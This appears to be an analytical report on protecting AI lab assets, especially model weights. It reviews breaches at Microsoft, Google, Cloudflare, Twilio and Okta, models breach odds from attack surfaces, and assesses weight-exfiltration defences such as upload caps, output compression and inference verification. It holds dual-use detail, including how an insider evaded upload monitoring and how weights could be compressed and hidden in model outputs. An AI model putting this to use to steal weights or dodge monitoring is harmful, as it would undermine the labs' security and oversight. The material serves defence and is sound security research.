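The third breach began in late November 2023, five months after Microsoft cancelled the stolen key. According to Microsoft's posts about the incident, a group it calls Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of an old test account by trying a few common passwords on many accounts, a method known as password spraying. The account had no multi-factor login and had access to an old test application with far-reaching permissions on Microsoft's corporate network. The group used these permissions to read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft noticed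 on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after the breach began. In March it disclosed that the group had also reached source code repositories and internal systems, partly with information from the stolen emails.

The US government attributes Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, yet the group got in by password spraying, which a hobbyist could do. Multi-factor login, one of RAND's measures for SL1, the lowest level, would probably have stopped it. Microsoft required multi-factor login on most accounts but had missed this one. It had also applied least privilege only partly, since the test account could reach executives' email without needing to. The Board's review did not cover this breach, but the Board said it was troubled that the breach came so soon after the previous one.

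Microsoft has since put "significant effort" into replacing outdated systems and improving basic security, according to *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), a note by one of the Board's members. The company had announced a programme for this, the Secure Future Initiative, in the same month that Midnight Blizzard broke in.

### Linwei Ding at Google

In the case most relevant to AI labs, a Google employee uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal Google account between May 2022 and May 2023. Linwei Ding had joined the company in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. The files described Google's custom AI chips and the systems that link thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large models. During the same period, Ding became chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another.

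The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives an unusually full list of the controls Ding had to get past. Google required two-factor login and checked each device before it could join the network. It limited sensitive documents to employees whose jobs involved them, logged file transfers, and ran a system to detect data leaving the company. An alert was supposed to go off if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account was active in another. Google also restricted network access for employees travelling to China. Prosecutors had a reason to describe these controls favourably, because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

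Most of these controls did not block Ding, because his job entitled him to read the documents and he used his own login and work laptop. He copied text and screenshots into the laptop's Notes app, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those. The Wire China's report on the trial quotes a member of Google's security team, who explained that this removed the details the monitoring software relied on, such as the author's name and the folder a document came from. The volume of traffic also made his files harder to spot. The software records about six million uploads and downloads a day, and Ding uploaded 129 files on his first day of uploading.

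Google missed two chances to catch Ding in December 2023. It noticed that he had uploaded another 66 files, some with information about employees, and suspected he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. When an investigator called him, Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The investigator closed the case without finding the earlier uploads. Ding took the call in China. He had given his badge to an intern, who scanned it at the office in California to make it look as if he was there. His badge and laptop were therefore on different continents. Google's location alert was meant to catch this, but Google did not flag the mismatch.

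At the end of that month, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access within about an hour, searched his past activity and found the uploads, 19 months after the first one. The logs had recorded the uploads, but nobody had had a reason to check. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but the trial testimony shows that Google detected it only after the tip.

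In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August, but the theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", which is different from intending to benefit it. In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and more than $189,000 in restitution, Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reported. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

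The harm to Google may have been small. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone or even opened them after uploading them, and a defence expert doubted that anyone could rebuild Google's systems from them. But the case is discouraging as a test of Google's controls, because a more careful thief might never have been caught. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and Ding pitched to investors in public, which a careful thief presumably would not have done.

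Google monitored uploads, but Ding evaded the monitoring with very little skill. The location alert is harder to classify because it should have worked, and Google has not explained why it didn't. It was partly applied at best.

### Similar attacks that met different defences

Breaches alone can't show how often a control works. Cases in which the same attackers tried the same method on several companies are more informative, because fewer things differ between the companies that kept the attackers out and those that didn't.

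In summer 2022, three Cloudflare employees gave away their passwords in a phishing campaign, but the attacker still could not log in. The fake login page also asked for a one-time code, and Cloudflare notes in a case study that relaying such codes defeats most two-factor systems. The three employees reached the page that asked for a code but had none to enter, because Cloudflare's security keys don't produce codes.

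At Twilio, which provides messaging services to other companies, the same kind of message also persuaded employees to enter their details, and the attackers reached customer accounts. Twilio later counted 209 affected customers and gave all its employees hardware keys. The two companies' reports agree on the main points, and Twilio had no reason to make Cloudflare's choice of security look good. Cloudflare's other defences may still have contributed to its better outcome. Cloudflare (2022) also credits its own products, and its staff blocked the attacker's network addresses. The fake page also tried to install remote-control software, which Cloudflare says its laptops would have blocked, though the attack never got far enough to test this.

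In the second case, attackers got in through a supplier. Salesloft's sales chatbot, Drift, connects to its customers' other software with tokens that let it read and update their records. In August 2025 attackers stole these tokens and used them to copy data from many companies' accounts with Salesforce, which stores customer records. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. The Cloud Security Alliance cites a Google estimate that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. One was the security company Tanium, which disclosed that the attackers had gained limited access to its Salesforce data, according to Cyber Daily.

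The attackers also had a valid token for the Salesforce account of Okta, a company that sells login systems. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that their attempts to use it failed because the account accepts connections only from approved network addresses. Okta had made this restriction workable by routing all its employees' traffic through a private network with fixed addresses. Okta reported the same result in *First Drift, now Gainsight*, after attackers stole tokens from another supplier that October.

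Both of these accounts come from Okta, which used the first to promote a security standard it supports. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop about a "short burst of attempts" from outside the approved range, but that is also the company's own account. It is plausible, because the control is simple and Okta admits that it was a target. The control would presumably not have stopped attackers who could send requests from Drift's own servers, since those addresses would have been on the approved list.

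Few companies had this protection. CyberScoop says that setting it up is manual, often laborious, and requires help from every supplier involved. Okta says that many suppliers don't offer it at all. So, unlike with the gaps at Microsoft, a company can want to adopt a control and be unable to. An alternative is to tie each token to the program that requested it, so a stolen copy is useless on another machine. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended this to cloud providers in 2024, more than a year before the Drift thefts.

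Cloudflare and Okta have both had breaches as well. In the Drift attack, Cloudflare lost text from its customers' support cases. Okta (2023) disclosed that an intruder had entered its customer-support system, where customers upload recordings of their browser activity. These recordings can contain tokens that let an attacker impersonate the customer. Each company's success is therefore evidence for a particular control, but only weak evidence of how secure the company is overall.

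### Absent, partly applied or defeated

The table sorts the main control failures in these cases.

| Incident | Control | State |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, 2009 | Patching | Defeated by a zero-day |
| Aurora, 2009 | Zero trust and hardware keys | Absent |
| Lapsus$ at Microsoft, 2022 | Protection of employee logins | Probably partly applied, but Microsoft published few details |
| Storm-0558, 2021 | Device checks | Partly applied: missed a device from an acquired company |
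| Storm-0558, 2023 | Key rotation | Partly applied: automatic on the business system only |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Checking that Microsoft had issued a token | Absent |
| Midnight Blizzard, 2023 | Multi-factor login and least privilege | Partly applied: missing on an old test account |
| Ding, 2022–23 | Monitoring of uploads | Defeated by copying into a notes app |
| Ding, 2023 | Location alert | Partly applied at best |
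| Twilio, 2022 | Hardware keys | Absent, or not required where it mattered |
| Drift customers, 2025 | Limits on where a token works | Absent at most victims, as far as is known |

In most of the failures, a control was missing or only partly applied. This supports the argument that AI labs should copy large technology firms, at least for defending against outside attackers. Two state-backed groups got into Microsoft through gaps that its own engineers knew how to close. If Microsoft had closed them, both groups would have needed a harder route.

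It is less reassuring that Microsoft, with its money and its experience of being attacked, had these gaps at all. Some had understandable causes. Microsoft stopped rotating keys because rotation had taken its service down, the infected device came with an acquisition, and the consumer login system was more than 20 years old. The Board still concluded that the company had given security too low a priority. Google's response to Aurora suggests that a large company can rebuild its login systems if its management wants to, though Google did so only after a serious breach. A young AI lab has fewer old systems to overlook, but it may be growing and changing faster than Microsoft was.

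The sorting also depends partly on how each control is described. Twilio's case counts as an absent control if the control is "hardware keys" and as a defeated one if it is "two-factor login". Once investigators know how an attacker got in, they can nearly always name a missing measure that would have helped, so the category of defeated controls is probably too small. Where the way in is still unknown, as with the theft of Microsoft's signing key, the table can cover only the later steps.

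Ding's case gives the least support to the argument for copying large firms. Google had roughly the recommended controls, yet an employee with ordinary access and no special skill spent a year taking the documents he wanted. Stricter monitoring might have caught him, but it would also have produced more false alarms among six million transfers a day. RAND's measures against insiders, such as interfaces that limit what anyone can copy, go further than those Google applied to these documents.

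### The cases that nobody publishes

All this evidence comes from breaches that someone noticed and made public, and discovery often depended on luck or on outsiders. A customer with an expensive licence and an alert it had built itself found the Storm-0558 breach. Ding had already handed in his notice and booked a one-way flight when Google received the tip about Beijing, and without it Google might have let him leave the country. Other breaches have probably gone undetected, and those are likely to be the work of more skilful attackers. The known cases therefore probably understate both how skilful attackers are and how often they defeat the controls.

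Companies don't disclose every breach they detect. Aurora hit more than two dozen companies, but according to the Board, only Google both confirmed it was a victim and publicly blamed China. Most of what is known about the campaign therefore comes from Google.

Successful defences are even harder to count. An attack that fails at the login page leaves little more than a few log entries, and Okta found the attempts on its Salesforce account only because it searched for them after hearing about Drift. Okta and Cloudflare then had a commercial reason to publish, since both sell security products. Other companies may block similar attacks every week without mentioning it, which would make standard practice look less effective than it is.

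Large firms also face more attacks than most organisations. Microsoft has over a billion customers, including governments, and security researchers have tracked Storm-0558 for more than 20 years. Three known serious breaches in two years would be a terrible record for a company that was rarely attacked, but nobody can tell whether it is a bad record for Microsoft without knowing how many attempts failed. The number of breaches at large firms therefore can't be used to calculate how often attacks succeed, or to forecast breaches at an AI lab.

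Cloudflare and Twilio faced roughly the same attack, as did Okta and the other Drift customers, so comparing them avoids some of these problems. These comparisons are the best public evidence that particular controls work. But both involve an outsider using a stolen password or token, which is the kind of attack that standard practice handles best. There is no similar comparison for attacks that use a zero-day or for those by a dishonest employee.

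## Does a large number of attack surfaces make a breach likely?

Past breaches don't show how likely a breach is at an AI lab, so people who think one is likely often argue from the number of attack surfaces. A lab has many, an attacker needs to get through only one, and a small chance of success on each adds up to a large chance overall. The reasoning is valid, but the overall chance depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

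### The arithmetic

Suppose attackers have n routes into a lab, and each has a probability p of working in a given year. If the routes are independent, so that what happens on one doesn't change the odds on another, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one works is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

RAND's list of 38 attack vectors gives an illustrative value for n. If p, the annual chance that an attack succeeds through a given vector, is 1%, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 32% a year. If p is 0.1%, that chance is about 3.7% a year and 17% over five years.

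When p is small, the chance of a breach is close to n multiplied by p, so halving the number of routes helps about as much as halving the chance on each. But a careful lab and a careless one probably have a similar number of routes, while their values of p could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. The number of routes alone is therefore a poor guide to a lab's risk.

Real routes also differ in how likely they are to be breached. If 37 of them each have a 0.1% chance and one, say a forgotten test account, has a 10% chance, the total chance of a breach is about 13%. Closing ten of the well-defended routes would reduce it only to 12%, while securing the test account as well as the rest would reduce it to 3.7%.

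The routes are unlikely to be independent either. A company that is slow to patch one system is probably slow to patch others, so its weaknesses tend to occur together. Without independence, 38 routes at 1% each could give a total risk anywhere from 1%, if they all work or all fail together, to 38%, if no two ever work in the same year. The formula's 32% is near the top of that range, so it probably overstates the risk somewhat for a given p.

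### Layers, and the weakness they share

An attacker who gets past one layer of defence usually meets another. If each layer lets through one attack in ten, regardless of what happened at the other layers, then two layers let through one in a hundred, three let through one in a thousand, and four let through one in ten thousand.

| Independent layers | Chance on one route in a year | At least one of 38 routes, one year | At least one of 38 routes, five years | One year, with a 2% shared weakness |
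|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 98% | Almost 100% | 98% |
| 2 | 1% | 32% | 85% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 17% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

An attacker may have to get past only one layer of security to read a staff forum, but four to copy the weights. With these invented numbers, a lab would suffer some kind of breach almost every year, but the chance of its weights being stolen within five years would be less than 2%.

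The last column drops the assumption that the layers are independent. Suppose one administrator account can switch off every layer, and attackers have a yearly chance q of 2% of stealing it. The total risk becomes 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n, which cannot fall below q however small p gets. A fourth layer now reduces the yearly risk from 5.7% to only 2.4%, and a fifth would reduce it to just over 2%. Over five years, the chance that attackers steal the account is nearly 10%.

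Hackers backed by the Iranian government used an employee's credentials to break into Stryker, an American medical technology company, according to This Week in Security's *AI can find bugs and flaws, but don't forget the cybersecurity basics*. They reached a central dashboard and used it to wipe tens of thousands of employees' devices in seconds.

Once a lab has three or four layers of defense, it probably gains more from finding weaknesses those layers share than from adding another layer. Finding them can be difficult because the shared weakness is often a tool the lab needs to manage thousands of machines at once.

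### What RAND's list can supply

RAND sorts its 38 vectors into nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking unpatched software; finding a zero-day |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking employees; cracking passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws or deliberate backdoors in encryption or login |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings; a less secure copy of the data |
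| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software; training an imitation of the model |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; picking up signals that equipment leaks |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a portable device; an armed break-in |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Compromised equipment or code; a supplier that holds information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; planted job candidates |

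RAND concludes that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation from the others. By the formula, if a lab made all four credential attacks impossible, 34 vectors would remain, and with p at 1% the yearly risk would fall only from 32% to 29%. This is a good reason to distrust any lab that points to one excellent control as evidence of its security.

The list is less useful as a value for n. RAND could have split "social engineering" (tricking people) into email, text messages and phone calls, which would have raised n without making anyone less safe. Some of the vectors are also later steps in an attack, such as expanding illegitimate access, which requires already having some. The value of n also depends on the attacker. The experts RAND consulted judged eight of the vectors likely to be feasible only for the two most capable classes of attacker, so a criminal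 group has at most 30, which gives 26% instead of 32%.

The experts' feasibility scores resemble estimates of p. Each score, from 1 to 5, roughly represents how likely a single operation by a given class of attacker is to carry out the attack. The experts judged whether the target would have the weakness, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead despite the cost and risk. They scored the most capable attacker in each class against an average technology company at about SL1, with only the most common protections. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, they assumed the company had it.

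These scores are unsuitable as values of p for several reasons. No rule converts a score of 3 into a percentage. Each score covers one operation, whereas p covers everything attackers try in a year, and RAND notes that more attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. A lab with hardware keys and device checks is also a much harder target than a company at SL1. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remain. Using the scores as p would probably overstate the risk of theft at a well-defended lab, but it could understate the risk at a lab that many groups attack repeatedly.

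The scores are also more certain for some vectors than for others. The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks, but their answers on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence varied widely. Most agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

### How often companies have incidents

The chance of an incident can also be estimated from past incidents, without guessing p. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) draws on a database of more than 150,000 publicly known security incidents. It estimates that a typical organisation has a 9.3% chance of at least one significant incident in a year, up from 2.5% in 2008. In the information sector, which includes software companies, the estimate is 8.4%. If 38 equal and independent routes produced the 9.3%, each would have about a 0.26% chance of leading to an incident in a year. This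 doesn't confirm the formula, because p can be chosen to fit any rate.

These estimates are rough, and they err in both directions. Cyentia Institute can include only incidents that became public, which makes its figures too low. But it calculates the rate only among organisations that have had a known incident, so it describes the result as an upper-bound estimate. It also counts anything that harmed the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's information, including system failures where nobody broke in.

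The study partially tests whether a larger attack surface means more breaches. Corporations with revenue above $100 billion a year have more staff, suppliers and systems than other companies, and they have about 620 times as many incidents as their number alone would suggest. They are also more attractive targets, and an incident at one of them is more likely to become public. But over 15 years, their yearly chance of an incident fell by a third or a half (the study gives both figures), while for smaller companies it more than doubled. The largest corporations' attack surfaces presumably grew over that period, so something must have more than offset the growth. The data don't show what did, but Cyentia Institute suggests larger security budgets as one possibility.

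Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from roughly the year to autumn 2025. It doesn't count companies that had no breach, so it can't be used to estimate one company's odds of having one. Attackers began 31% of these breaches by exploiting a software flaw and 13% by abusing credentials, previously the most common way in. Cyentia Institute found misused accounts in 46% of incidents in 2024 and attacks on public-facing software in 34%, but it can assign several methods to the same incident.

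The two sources differ even more about third parties. Verizon found that 48% of breaches involved a third party, 60% more than the year before, while Cyentia Institute found that attackers came through a trusted outside relationship in 12% of incidents. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. ASIS International, a security professionals' association, quoted the leader of Verizon's research as saying that the 2025 figure included flaws in suppliers' software, because a company's choice of supplier affects whether it is vulnerable. A bug in a commercial product can therefore count as third-party involvement even if nobody attacked the supplier.

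On either definition, a lab cannot close these routes alone. Verizon found that only 23% of third-party organisations had completely fixed missing or badly secured multi-factor login on their cloud accounts. Fixing half of the problems with weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took almost eight months. But a breach at a supplier often does not spread to its customers. Cyentia Institute has found that 99% of the companies in the Global 2000, a list of very large firms, have connections to suppliers with recent breaches. If most of those breaches had spread, nearly every large company would have an incident every year.

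All these rates mainly reflect attacks by criminals. Verizon found that 84% of breaches in the information sector had a financial motive and 16% involved espionage. A frontier lab probably attracts more spies than an average software company, so neither source's figures apply directly to it.

### What AI changed in 2026

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to searches with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady at about 1.4%.

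If the number of recorded flaws doubled and the exploited share stayed the same, twice as many flaws would be exploited, so the percentage is less reassuring than it sounds. The counts are more reassuring, at least for the first half of 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that recorded flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%, to 495. The exploited share had been 1.9% a year earlier (VulnCheck, *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026). Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of the flaws being published, much as in 2024 and 2025.

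It is too early to know whether this will last. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after someone records it, and much of the increase is very recent. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 recorded flaws in the first eight months of 2026. It also warns against dividing exploited flaws by recorded ones, since the number of recorded flaws rose partly because more organisations can now issue the official identifiers.

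Attackers have also become faster, though it is unclear by how much. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) states that AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. Garrity found a smaller drop, from 120 days to 80, in the median time between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation. Both can be true, since a few attackers may be very fast while most exploited flaws are still not exploited for weeks.

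Defenders have meanwhile become slower at fixing flaws. Verizon found that the median organisation took 43 days to fix a critical flaw fully, up from 32, and had 50% more of them to fix. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of critical flaws in 2025, down from 38%. A lab that patched its production systems within 21 days, as RAND asks at SL2, would be well ahead of the median organisation and most attackers. It would still be exposed to the 23% of exploited flaws in Garrity's data that attackers were using on or before the day the flaws were published.

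Many of the exploited flaws matter little to a lab. A third were in software for managing websites, which a lab has no reason to run near model weights. But Garrity also lists 28 flaws in AI products. Attackers broke into one of these products, a tool called LangFlow, and collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude.

So far, AI seems to have made familiar attacks easier more than it has created new ones. In Verizon's data, less than 2.5% of the malicious software that attackers developed with AI used rare techniques. In the formula, easier attacks raise p but leave n unchanged, because attackers can try each route more often. With three layers, the yearly risk is 3.7% if attackers try each route once and about 32% if they make ten independent attempts on each, which cancels the benefit of the third layer. The risk rises this much only if the attempts are independent.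 Sending ten times as many phishing messages to employees with hardware keys gains an attacker very little, but searching ten times as often for a new flaw may well find one.

This is probably why many security bodies still recommend the basics. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in 2026 that good security practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen. An executive at Verizon, which sells security services, said that the fundamentals "remain the most effective defense". This Week in Security describes government tests in which AI models carried out multi-stage attacks on weakly defended networks by themselves, but had limited or mixed success on more complex ones. Results like these go out of date quickly as models improve. An agency's statements about the attacks it has seen also exclude those that nobody noticed.

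### The defenders' reply

People who favour standard practice object that the number of routes isn't fixed, because a lab can remove some of them. Deleting an unused account or a spare copy of the weights eliminates the chance of an attack through it, which monitoring cannot do. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) recommends removing inactive accounts partly for this reason, and Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft through a forgotten test account.

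A lab can't eliminate every attack route. It needs employees and suppliers, and it needs to keep its models online for customers, which RAND treats as a serious constraint on how far a lab can isolate its models.

Defenders also point out that an attack takes several steps. The intruder may have to steal a login, pass the device check, gain wider permissions, reach the servers with the weights and get the file out. If each of these five steps has a 50% chance of working, the whole attack has about a 3% chance. Because the defender can stop the attack by blocking any one step, the familiar saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once is misleading.

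But the number of ways to complete each step also matters. If the intruder has three independent ways to complete each step, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing a step rises to 87.5% and the chance of completing all five rises to 51%. Both sides are therefore partly right. A long chain of steps protects a lab well only if there are few ways to complete each step, and limiting those ways is easier around a few weight servers than across the whole company.

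Some evidence suggests that the worst incidents rarely need unusual methods. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020), a special edition on extreme losses, examined 103 of the largest incidents from 2015 to 2019, which had a median cost of $47 million. Most involved the same stolen credentials, backdoors and unpatched flaws as ordinary incidents, although states were behind one in five. Few involved insiders, but the study may miss the kind of theft that labs should worry about most, because an employee who quietly copied a file would cause no loss that anyone could report.

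Detection can stop an attack partway through. If a lab has a 20% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each of the five steps, about a third of otherwise successful attacks still succeed. At 50% a step, about 3% do. Detection also makes it harder to try again, since the lab can close the route and cancel the stolen login. The cyber insurer Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) accepts that prevention will sometimes fail and argues that outcomes then depend on how well a company contains the attack.

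These calculations assume that the lab notices the intruder before the last step. Microsoft failed to do so with Midnight Blizzard, as did Google with Linwei Ding. State-backed groups are especially hard to catch, and RAND says most of their intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. The chance of detecting those attackers at each step may be closer to zero than to 20%.

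## Are model weights easier or harder to protect than user data and source code?

Model weights are much larger than the emails, customer records and source code that technology firms usually guard, so they take longer to steal. This makes them easier to protect from an intruder working over the network, provided the lab limits how much data can leave. But they are also harder to protect because a lab has to run copies of them on many machines, some owned by other companies. A rival can also gain much of what makes a model valuable without taking the weights.

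### How long a theft takes

Once a thief has reached the weights, the time needed to steal them is:

time = size of the file ÷ outgoing rate that escapes notice

A thief who can send out 10 GB a day unnoticed would need 200 days to steal weights that fill 2 TB (2,000 GB). The table applies the same rate to two other assets. Its figure for user text assumes that an average user receives ten pages a day from a model, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) does.

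| What the thief takes | Approximate size | Time at 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 2 TB | 200 days |
| One day of text for a million users | 30 GB | 3 days |
| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 MB | 17 seconds |

Each day of delay gives the lab another chance to notice the theft. If the lab has a 1% chance of catching the thief on any given day, the thief gets away with the user text 97% of the time but with the weights only 13% of the time. Stopping early doesn't help someone stealing weights much either, because part of a model is worth far less than the whole. Half of the user text would still contain half a million people's conversations.

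### Limits on outgoing data

Large files are slow to steal only if the connection is slow. An ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second link can carry 2 TB in under half an hour, so the lab has to limit outgoing data to a much lower rate. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* recommends setting this rate according to the size of the model and enforcing it in hardware, so that the limit still holds if the lab fails to detect the intruder.

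*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains the appeal of limiting outgoing data. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, however they got in. Most controls at large technology firms block one kind of route, such as a stolen password. A cap on outgoing data applies to nearly every digital route, including those that start with a zero-day, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

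Limiting how much data leaves the lab is difficult because the lab also has to send out the model's answers. Brown and colleagues consider a model roughly the size of GPT-4, with 3.6 TB of weights and 100 million daily users. If each user receives ten pages a day, the answers total 3 TB a day, nearly the size of the weights, so a cap of 10 GB a day would shut the service down.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post, suggests a way to compress a model's answers. An inner data centre holds the strong model, and an outer one serves customers and holds a weaker model whose theft the lab could tolerate. The inner centre also has a copy of the weaker model, so it can work out which words the outer centre would predict. Those words take almost no data to send, and only the words the weaker model would not have predicted take much. The post gives a rough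 guess that this might shrink text a hundredfold.

Measured results are more modest so far. Rinberg and colleagues shrank chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size by adapting a small model to each topic. Asking the strong model to rewrite its answers briefly worked better, cutting competition maths answers to between 3% and 4% of their original size. A tenfold reduction would shrink 3 TB of daily output to 300 GB, and a thief who could use all 3 TB for stolen data would need 12 days to take the 3.6 TB model. With a hundredfold reduction, it would take 120 days. In practice the thief could use only a fraction of the output, because customers would notice if their answers were nonsense.

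The Redwood post, whose author is not a security expert, gave the scheme about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing attackers to break into the building, and about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence. These odds assumed that a lab's best model generates about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), give or take a few orders of magnitude. A model as popular as the one in Brown and colleagues' example would be near or beyond the top of that range within a year. The scheme therefore works best for a lab's strongest models, provided they have few users.

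Rinberg and colleagues also tested a much more restricted interface. A small model, Claude Haiku, answers a question and then asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own answer. The larger Claude Opus replies, so only ten bits leave the protected servers. Of the problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus had got right, Haiku then corrected 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But Haiku did almost as well on several tests when it answered its own questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of problems, it corrected 7.9% with Opus's help and 6.5% without. Opus could also see the correct answer, which it could not do with a real customer. A lab that offered its best model only in this form would be selling something much closer to the small model.

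Labs have started to use simpler limits. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes controls on outgoing traffic that take advantage of the weights' large size and can block a suspicious transfer. In May 2025, the company still expected to need time to lower the limits enough to make theft very difficult for an attacker already deep in its systems. It also found that setting limits forced it to learn how data left its internal systems, which improved its detection. Anthropic designed these protections to defend against non-state attackers.

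A cap can also slow researchers, who may run a model far more heavily than any customer. The Redwood post suggests giving researchers machines next to the inner data centre, with a second cap between those machines and the outside world. The *SL5 Standard* similarly recommends placing systems that need a lot of data inside the protected area. Researchers could then work at full speed, but the lab would have to trust more people and software inside the boundary.

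### Compressing the weights

The 200-day estimate is for weights sent at full size, but a thief could compress them first. Companies also compress models, but they need the compressed model to run quickly for customers, while a thief can accept a copy that takes a lot of work to restore. Brown and colleagues found that this makes much stronger compression possible, and estimate that a thief could shrink weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of ability.

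In the example, compressing the weights by a factor of 16 cuts the time needed to steal them from 200 days to 12.5, and a factor of 100 cuts it to 2. If the thief has a 1% chance of being caught each day, the chance of success rises from 13% to 88% with the first level of compression and 98% with the second. The compressed weights are then about as easy to exfiltrate as the user text.

The evidence for compressing weights 16 times is much better than the evidence for 100 times. The lower figure comes from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The paper's reported numbers work out to nearer 14 times than 16, however. A model with 7 billion parameters dropped from 70.5% to 48.5% when compressed about 11 times, although the researchers spent far less effort on restoring it. The figure of 100 rests on a 70-billion-parameter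 model whose compressed weights closely matched the originals, but Brown and colleagues did not test whether that model could still answer questions.

A cautious lab would still plan for the higher figure, because larger models seemed easier to compress and a thief who found a better way to compress them would not publish it.

The time also depends on what the service sends out, because images and sound can hide more stolen data than text can. The next table uses Brown and colleagues' assumptions for the 3.6 TB model, which are that the thief controls 200,000 customer accounts and can hide data in a tenth of what those accounts receive.

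| What an average user receives each day | Weights at full size | Weights compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 6 days | Under 5 hours |

A service that outputs voice as well as text therefore loses most of the protection provided by the large size of the model's weights. Brown and colleagues suggest producing images and sound on separate servers, so that the servers holding the main model's weights need to send out only text.

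Brown and colleagues also tried to protect the weights themselves. Training a model so that its weights compress badly made compression only 3% to 10% harder. They also considered an idea raised in the Redwood post, which is to keep rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. They found a way to undo this for a single layer of a model, though rebuilding a whole model was much harder.

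### Checking answers for hidden data

An intruder who controls the servers that run a model could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes detecting this by checking a sample of answers against what the model should have written.

The check relies on the lab being able to closely reproduce a language model's answers. The model picks each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. Running the same model again with the same question and seed should therefore give almost the same answer. The lab logs the question, answer and seed of every exchange. An isolated server then takes a random sample from the log and calculates how likely the model was to choose each token. If an answer contains too many unlikely tokens, the security team investigates.

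Some differences occur without any theft, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could have come out more than one way for this reason. A thief who wants to stay hidden can change only these tokens, and only to values that rounding could have produced. The check also takes fairly little compute, since a model can examine all the tokens of a finished answer at once but has to write them one at a time.

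The researchers tested the idea on four openly available models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. For the largest, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing text to carry hidden data, which makes the theft at least 200 times slower. Stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. With the same slowdown, stealing the heavily compressed weights in the 2 TB example would take more than a year instead of 2 days. By then the lab may well have released a better model, which would make the stolen one worth much less.

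Two things make this result less certain. First, the paper gives the false alarm rate as under 1% in its summary and 0.01% in its main text. In a 500-token answer, the higher rate would mean up to five false alarms, while the lower would mean one in about every twenty answers, which a security team could handle much more easily. Second, a skilled attacker might find questions that leave the model more freedom than the ordinary conversations the researchers sampled.

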